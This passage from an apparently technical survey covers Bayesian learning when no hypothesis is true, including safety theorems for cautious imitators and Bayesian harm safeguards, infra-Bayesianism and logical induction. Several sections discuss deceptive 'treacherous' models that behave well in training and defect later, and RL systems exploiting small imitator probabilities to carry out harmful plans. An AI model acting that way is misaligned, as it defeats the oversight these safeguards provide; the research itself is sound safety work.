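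When the hypothesis class is wrong, the learner also has to decide which inputs matter most. Jiawei Ge and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary maximum likelihood needs no correction for covariate shift if the class contains the truth. In a misspecified problem, it can help to give more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. For example, the straight line fitted earlier to $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a mean squared error of about 0.015 if all the inputs in use lie between 0.9 and 1. A line fitted only to the training inputs in that range has an error below 0.000001. However, it uses only a tenth of the data, and the learner has to know in advance which inputs it will meet.

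### A learner that chooses its own data

In active learning, the learner picks which measurements to make, so a false model can affect both the data and the conclusions. The standard Bayesian method chooses the measurement with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, calculated using the learner's own model.

Under a straight-line model, inputs at the two ends of the range are the most informative about the slope. If the truth is $y = x^2$ on the range from 0 to 1 and the learner measures only at the ends, it will settle on $y = x$. This line matches the curve at both points, so further measurements there make the learner more certain without revealing the curvature. Over the whole range, its mean squared error is 1/30, six times the 1/180 it would reach with enough inputs chosen at random.

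Tang and colleagues divide the error of such a learner into three parts. If $f^*$ is the true function, $\bar f$ the best function in the class and $\hat f$ the one the learner ends up with, then the mean squared error on the inputs of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

The terms are the error due to misspecification, the error in finding the best function, and an interaction between them. Suppose the best function is 2 units too high at some input. The squared error there is 9 if the learner's function is another unit higher, but only 1 if it is a unit lower than the best function. Tang and colleagues call these cases error amplification and de-amplification. In the straight-line example, the interaction averages out to zero, so the entire increase comes from the second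 term, which is 5/180. For nonlinear models, the interaction generally matters. In a realizable problem, it is zero because the best function is the true one.

The R-IDeA method uses this analysis to change how the learner picks measurements. It multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first favours inputs similar to those the model will receive in use. The second favours inputs where the learner's function is likely to be wrong in the same direction as the best function, so that new data can correct it. Nobody knows the best function, so the method trains a substitute that fits the data but makes different predictions from the current model.

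In simulations with misspecified models, R-IDeA had a lower error than the standard method and random selection. The tasks were to fit a line to a curve, to locate the sources of a sound, and to choose when to take blood samples after a patient receives a drug. In the sound experiment, the standard method's error rose slightly as it collected data, even though its inputs became more like the test inputs. R-IDeA had the lowest error although its inputs were the least like them, so covariate shift cannot fully explain the errors.

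The theory behind the method is less complete than these results suggest. The error bound applies to a learner that picks the single best-fitting function from a finite class, whereas the experiments used Bayesian learners. Tang and colleagues also don't know how close the bound is to the actual error.

### Safety theorems that need a true hypothesis

Some proposals for safe AI use Bayesian inference to limit the chance of disaster, and they require much more than good average predictions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a learner that acts in place of a human demonstrator. The environment never resets, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

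Their imitator counts a model of the demonstrator as plausible if its posterior probability is above some threshold $\alpha$. The probability that the imitator takes an action is the lowest that any plausible model gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose there are two plausible models. One gives "send" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator sends with probability 0.6, deletes with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

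"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts, and that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rare. The limit depends on how often the imitator asks. If the true model is in the set the imitator considers plausible, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When it asks for help, the demonstrator picks the action. So if $q$ is the probability of asking, any action is at most $1+q$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. Over a run in which the probabilities of asking add up to 5, any course of events is at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely, so a one-in-a-billion disaster would have a probability of at most about 148 in a billion.

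In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the paper, Cohen states that the proof assumes realizability, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the true model of the demonstrator. He says the imitator avoids the usual difficulty of modeling a world that contains itself, because it can simply be bigger than the demonstrator. He warns that the result does not mean mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue goals of their own, will be easy to eliminate in practice, and says the bounds could probably be much tighter.

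*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) takes a similar approach. A Bayesian system estimates the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action, so that a safeguard can block the action if the risk is too high. But it is uncertain which theory of the world is true, and the true theory might currently have a low posterior probability.

The solution relies on the fact that the posterior probability of a true theory rarely falls far. Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $P(i^*)$ its prior probability. If the data come from $i^*$, the expected value of one divided by its posterior probability never rises from one observation to the next. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of $i^*$ never drops below $\delta P(i^*)$, however much data arrive. With that probability, the true risk of harm at every step satisfies

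$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \;\leq\; \sup_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

where the right side takes the largest value over all theories $i$. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.05, so its posterior probability probably never falls below 0.00005. If a theory with nearly all the posterior probability puts the risk at one in a million, and a theory with posterior probability 0.0000001 puts it at 50%, the bound is 2%.

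Keeping a set of plausible theories, as the imitator does, gives a tighter bound. If the threshold $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when it does, the true risk is at most the highest risk given by any theory in the set. In the example, a threshold just below 0.00005 would exclude the alarming theory and reduce the bound to one in a million. Choosing the threshold requires a lower limit on $P(i^*)$, which is difficult to justify when nobody knows which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues list problems that must be solved before the theorems could support a practical safeguard.

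In both cases, the guarantee can fail completely if the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose a demonstrator picks between two actions with equal probability, but the imitator has only two models, which give the first action probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The imitator drops any model whose posterior probability falls below 1%. At first it asks the demonstrator for help half the time, because the models disagree. After 100 observed actions, it has dropped one of the models in 62% of runs, as in the example with two coins. In those runs, it never asks again and takes one of the actions 75% of the time. Likewise, if every theory in the safeguard's class leaves out some way of causing harm, they can all rate a harmful action as safe. Agreement between hypotheses is evidence of safety only if one of them is true, or close enough to the truth about the harm in question.

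### When a small probability is enough

Including the true hypothesis among those a Bayesian model considers does not always prevent failures. Developers often train a system to earn rewards while penalising it for behaving differently from a model that imitates people, as measured by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a fully Bayesian imitator is a poor choice here, because the system can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator has not ruled out.

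The inequality behind the regret bound holds for every hypothesis in the class, including a dangerous one. Suppose the true demonstrator would never carry out some harmful plan, but the imitator gives a posterior probability of 0.001 to a hypothesis under which the demonstrator certainly would. The imitator then gives the whole plan a probability of at least 0.001, however many steps it has. The total penalty for following the plan is therefore at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, whereas it would be infinite if it were calculated from the demonstrator's actual behaviour.

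The paper recommends Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator as a replacement. If the true model is plausible and assigns zero probability to the plan's harmful step, so does the imitator. The paper shows that, for a small enough threshold $\alpha$, the resulting penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator. The system must be allowed to decline to act when the imitator would ask for help. The paper acknowledges that continuing to need human oversight may be a significant drawback.

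### How many questions would the imitator ask?

The amount of oversight needed depends on the prior. In the discussion of Cohen's post, a commenter describes a case with $N$ equally probable models of the demonstrator, only one of which is true, and $N$ decisions, one of which is dangerous. The imitator doesn't know which decision is dangerous, and at each one the false models disagree with the true model in a way that makes a false alarm indistinguishable from a real one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions is therefore proportional to one divided by the prior probability of the true model. A model that takes 1,000 bits to describe might have a prior probability of about $10^{-301}$, which would require far too many questions.

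Cohen replies that such a case is very unrealistic. Early in learning, he expects at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true model to make a wrong prediction at each observation, so their number should fall quickly. Later, the important comparison is between the probability of the true model and that of the treacherous models, which behave well until a chosen moment.

Another commenter sketches an algorithm that makes this comparison explicit. It assumes that the true model has a prior probability of at least $\delta$ (here a bound on the prior, not a failure probability), that all malign models together have at most $\varepsilon$, and that every model is deterministic. When choosing between two actions, the learner asks unless the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than $\varepsilon$ or all the remaining models agree. In either case, the malign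 models cannot have changed the decision.

While the total remaining weight is well above $\varepsilon$, each question eliminates about half of it, because the two sides are nearly equal. After that, each question eliminates at least one model with a weight of $\delta$ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this comes to about 20 plus 1,000. The first commenter accepts the calculation but thinks the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ could be enormous. The commenter also doubts that efficient learning methods would keep many hypotheses running at once, and worries that many such systems might all stop and ask at the same time.

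Greater safety also requires more questions. If the imitator may raise the chance of a catastrophe by at most a given percentage over the demonstrator's, the number of questions must grow at least in inverse proportion to that percentage. Going from 10% to 1% therefore takes at least ten times as many questions. Cohen agrees, and says the bound he proved is worse than this.

### Is realizability the main weakness?

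People disagree about whether the main weakness of these results is the realizability assumption or the difference between Bayesian inference and deep learning. Those who think it is realizability argue that, in a Bayesian setting, the assumption lets us treat the real environment as if it had been drawn from the prior. If the training environments are also drawn from the prior, a model can't tell training from deployment, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other. On this argument, anyone who thinks a model could do so must believe the assumption is false.

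The other side replied that giving the true model a positive prior probability is not enough. Gradient descent may work more like a search for the single most probable hypothesis than like an average over all of them. Such a search will select a deceptive model over the true one if the deceptive model has a higher prior probability and behaves identically in training. After the two sides clarified what realizability meant, the critic agreed that the difficulty lay in that assumption, but seriously questioned whether it could apply in practice. The critic also thought it was probably impossible to stop a competitive system from telling training and deployment apart.

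What can go wrong depends on the learner. Suppose the deceptive model has twice the prior weight of the true one, and no other model fits the training data. A search for the most probable hypothesis always picks the deceptive model, even though the problem is realizable. The cautious imitator keeps both, since the true model still has a posterior probability of 1/3, and asks for help when their predictions first differ. Realizability is the crucial assumption for the imitator, but it would not be enough for an ordinary trained network, because training produces one set of weights and nothing forces that network to compare its predictions with those of the alternatives.

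One could defend the imitator by arguing that its class need not contain the exact truth, only a best realistic hypothesis that is harmless. Critics answer that there may be no single best hypothesis, and that the leading one can keep changing, as it does with the two coins. Even a unique best hypothesis would not restore the proof, because only a true hypothesis has a guaranteed minimum posterior probability. Some commenters hope to replace realizability with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning designed for worlds that no single hypothesis describes, though one is fairly uncertain that it will work.

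## Can a theory of rational learning do without realizability?

Most guarantees about a Bayesian's beliefs and actions require one of its hypotheses to be true. Theorists have tried to remove this requirement either by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the truth or by giving up the idea that any hypothesis describes the whole world.

### Agents that predict each other

Enlarging the class is hardest when the world contains other learners. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for Bayesian players whose priors cover that class.

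In a small example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One of these strategies never defects first. A Bayesian who expects the opponent to use a strategy from the class will cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This is also a strategy in the class, so both players have a grain of truth.

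The example fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks the opponent may be using tit-for-tat might gain by defecting once and then cooperating again, which no strategy in the class would do. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

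Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program with access to random numbers outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The programs can consult the oracle too, so their output may depend on its answers. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

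The oracle needs random answers to handle programs that are built to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule for that case permits a random answer.

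The same idea works in games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. A player who tried to predict the opponent by simulation would have to simulate the opponent simulating the player, and so on without end. Each player can instead ask a reflective oracle which action has the higher expected reward. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle's random answer determines the choice.

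The class that solves the grain-of-truth problem consists of the strategies that programs can compute using the oracle. No program can compute the oracle itself, but Leike and colleagues show that one such oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) complete this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They note that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which Bayesian players know the game and see each other's moves. They prove that if the players' priors cover the class, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. This is surprising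 because the equilibrium of matching pennies requires players to randomise, which a Bayesian never needs to do.

If the players do not know the game, a Bayesian may never learn to play well, because an action that could cause a permanent loss may seem too dangerous to try. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, which acts on hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior, converges in this case. It learns the game by trying actions that a cautious player would avoid. Whether or not the players know the game, they must also share an oracle.

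### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. An embedded Bayesian agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including its own behaviour, so it predicts its actions as well as its observations. It can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about other agents.

Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent will defect if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own. An embedded agent that gives probability $q$ to the other making the same choice expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $5-4q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 71%.

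The agent's prior gives it a reason to expect such similarity. Under a prior that favours short programs, like Solomonoff's, a universe with two copies of the same agent is more probable than a universe with two unrelated agents, because a program can describe the agent once and use that description twice.

The paper proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts approximately optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agents get their grain of truth from a reflective oracle, so this theory has the same computational requirements.

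### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Scientists do not list every possible theory before collecting data, but a standard Bayesian can never adopt a hypothesis it left out at the start. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an open-minded Bayesianism that lets the learner add hypotheses later. In one version, the learner reserves some prior probability for hypotheses nobody has formulated yet. When someone proposes one, the learner gives it part of the reserve and calculates its posterior as if the hypothesis had been included from the start.

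*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this learner can lose the usual guarantee of convergence, even after someone has formulated the true hypothesis. This can happen when people endlessly propose new hypotheses made to fit the past data. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner already considers that possibility. The fair-coin hypothesis gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis under which the observed sequence was certain and the next toss has a 0.9 chance of heads. Even if the new hypothesis has only a thousandth of the fair-coin hypothesis's prior weight, its posterior weight is about 1,000 times larger, so the learner's forecast moves close to 0.9.

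The new hypothesis will soon predict badly, but another can take its place, and if this keeps happening the forecasts never settle at 0.5. Halving the prior weight of each successive hypothesis does not prevent this, because one more toss before the next proposal makes up for the halving. If only finitely many new hypotheses arrive, the ordinary guarantee applies after the last one.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat each new hypothesis as if its past forecasts had been the same as the learner's. A hypothesis that gets 0.1% of the prior then starts with 0.1% of the posterior, and it can gain more only by predicting new data well. They prove that once someone has formulated the true hypothesis, the learner's next-step forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The drawbacks are that a good new theory gets no credit for explaining old data and that the learner still depends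 on someone thinking of the true hypothesis.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows a hypothesis to leave some questions open. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. For a single coin, it could be the statement that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45. If $\Psi$ is such a set and $f$ is the reward from some plan, the agent values the plan by its worst-case expected reward,

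$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

and chooses the plan with the highest value.

On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the idea with an endless sequence of bits in which half the bits are always 0 and the other half could be anything. Suppose the even-numbered bits are the ones fixed at 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0. Before each bit, the agent can bet on its value or pass. A correct bet wins \$1 and a wrong one loses \$1.10.

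The agent bets on 0 for every even-numbered bit and always wins. It passes on odd-numbered bits, because betting on either value could lose \$1.10 and choosing at random loses \$0.05 on average. It is therefore sure to win \$50 over 100 bits.

A Bayesian agent has to forecast the odd-numbered bits too. Suppose the agent is certain that the even-numbered bits are 0 and gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, one that each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.25 and the other that this probability is 0.75. If the odd-numbered bits alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, then after each 1 the agent bets that the next odd-numbered bit will also be 1. It makes 25 losing bets and ends with \$22.50. If each odd-numbered bit is instead 1 with probability 0.75, the Bayesian agent wins about \$72 on average, while the infra-Bayesian agent still wins \$50.

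Adding a hypothesis that the odd-numbered bits alternate would fix this Bayesian's mistake but not the general problem. Averaging over the convex set doesn't help either, because the result is a single distribution that makes definite forecasts for every bit. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian with limited computing power can consider only distributions it can compute, so the Bayesian is certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the simple part of the world and allow the rest to be arbitrarily complex.

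The agent can also have a prior over many such sets. Kosoy says that if the world lies within one of them, the agent can learn this and use it. An infra-Bayesian could therefore also consider the hypothesis that the odd-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.75.

### Why updating needs more than a set

Updating every distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers a bet that wins \$1 on heads and loses \$0.90 on tails. A second, independent coin has an unknown chance of heads, anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees neither coin, but learns whether they match before deciding whether to bet.

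The plan to bet in either case is worth \$0.05 on average, whatever the second coin's bias. But if the agent learns that the coins match, the chance that the fair coin shows heads becomes the second coin's unknown chance of heads. That could be zero, so the worst-case value of betting is −\$0.90. The worst case is the same if the agent learns that the coins don't match. The agent therefore always refuses a bet that it had planned to accept.

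Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching an offset $b$ to each distribution $\mu$, which keeps track of what the plan would have earned if the agent had observed something else. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update, apart from a final rescaling, as

$$(\mu, b) \;\mapsto\; \left(\mu L,\; b + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,g]\right)$$

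where $L$ is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and $g$ is the plan's reward. In the example, after a match, betting has a total value of \$0.05 for every possible bias. Refusing has a worst-case value of −\$0.45, because if the second coin always lands heads, the plan would have lost \$0.90 in the half of cases where the coins differ. The agent therefore keeps to its plan.

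### What the regret bounds guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how quickly such an agent can learn. Each hypothesis $M$ gives every action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over what the agent might observe. In each round, the environment can pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that happened before. Over $T$ rounds, the agent's regret is

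$$T \max_{a} \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}] \;-\; \text{expected total reward}$$

The first term is the highest reward the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known $M$ from the start. Regret here compares the agent with that guaranteed reward, not with the log loss of the best hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy do not compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, because earlier work showed that regret measured that way can grow exponentially with episode length.

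Several hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret for all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the bits example, if every bit is 0, the hypothesis about even-numbered bits guarantees only \$0.50 per bit, but the hypothesis that all bits are 0 guarantees \$1. An agent with both hypotheses in its class will approach \$1 per bit.

One of the regret bounds is for an agent that acts in separate episodes, with a finite number of situations and actions. This bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $T$ is now the number of episodes. An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the limit on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10 under the new bound and about 4.6 under the old one. But the new bound grows faster with the number of situations, so it is better only when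 there are enough episodes. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

These results weaken realizability, but the class must still contain a hypothesis whose sets always include what the environment does. The hypothesis that anything might happen always meets this requirement, but it guarantees only what the agent could earn against an all-powerful opponent, which may be nothing.

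### The cost of caution

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with a Bayesian agent on a choice between two options, which pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Only the Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the world being risky. The table gives each agent's median total expected regret, relative to the best choice for someone who knows the true world.

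| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, and equals the regret from choosing the worse option 99 times. The median leaves out the Bayesian agent's losses in the rare risky worlds, but these losses could raise its average regret by only about 10.

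The experiment also tests a bad prior rather than a hypothesis class that excludes the truth, because the Bayesian who does badly in risky worlds gives them some prior probability, but too little.

In another experiment, the agent knows only that one option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always picks the second, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an opponent could be making the first option look attractive as a trap. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

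A wider hypothesis class could reduce this caution. If the class also contained the hypothesis that each option's chance of paying stays constant, an agent with low regret would learn to use the better option. This works less well for traps, because the agent may have to try an option to find out whether it is safe. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss per round does not shrink as it would under Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

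### A market instead of a hypothesis class

Logical induction is a standard for judging a learner without assuming that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to deal with logical uncertainty. They treat the learner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out false.

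A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for buying and selling shares. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. A learner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a slow program computes a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0, and the learner prices statements about bits the program has not yet computed. If the learner kept pricing the statement that an even-numbered bit is 0 at \$0.95 or less, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to compute that bit, and then buy another. The trader would never risk more than \$0.95 at a time, but its profits would grow without limit, by at least \$0.05 per share. The prices must therefore eventually stay above \$0.95, and the same argument works for any price below \$1. The trader does not have to predict the odd-numbered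 bits, just as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does not have to describe them.

The criterion also deals with statements about the market itself, such as "today's price of this statement is below \$0.50". This statement would be true and worth \$1 if its price were clearly below \$0.50, and false and worth nothing if its price were clearly above. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the price converges to \$0.50. A reflective oracle similarly gives a random answer to a program that contradicts it.

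Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable learner can meet the criterion, but their algorithm must account for every efficient trader and is far too slow to use. The criterion also concerns the long run, so a learner that meets it can assign bad probabilities for a very long time. And it governs beliefs, so turning them into actions requires a separate theory.

### How close are these learners to trained networks?

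*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that its theory is a useful idealisation of agents built from large pretrained models, because they too predict both their own actions and their observations. But it notes that developers usually use the pretrained model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent uses its predictions to plan. A deployed network also does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it cannot keep refining its estimates of a reflective oracle's answers until they converge.

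Infra-Bayesian agents also differ from trained networks in that they prepare for the worst distribution in a set. Ordinary training minimises average loss on the examples, and that objective doesn't require a network to do the same. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only simple repeated choices with a small number of hypotheses. They list continuous environments, large hypothesis classes and learned function approximators such as neural networks as open problems. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a network that meets the logical induction criterion either.
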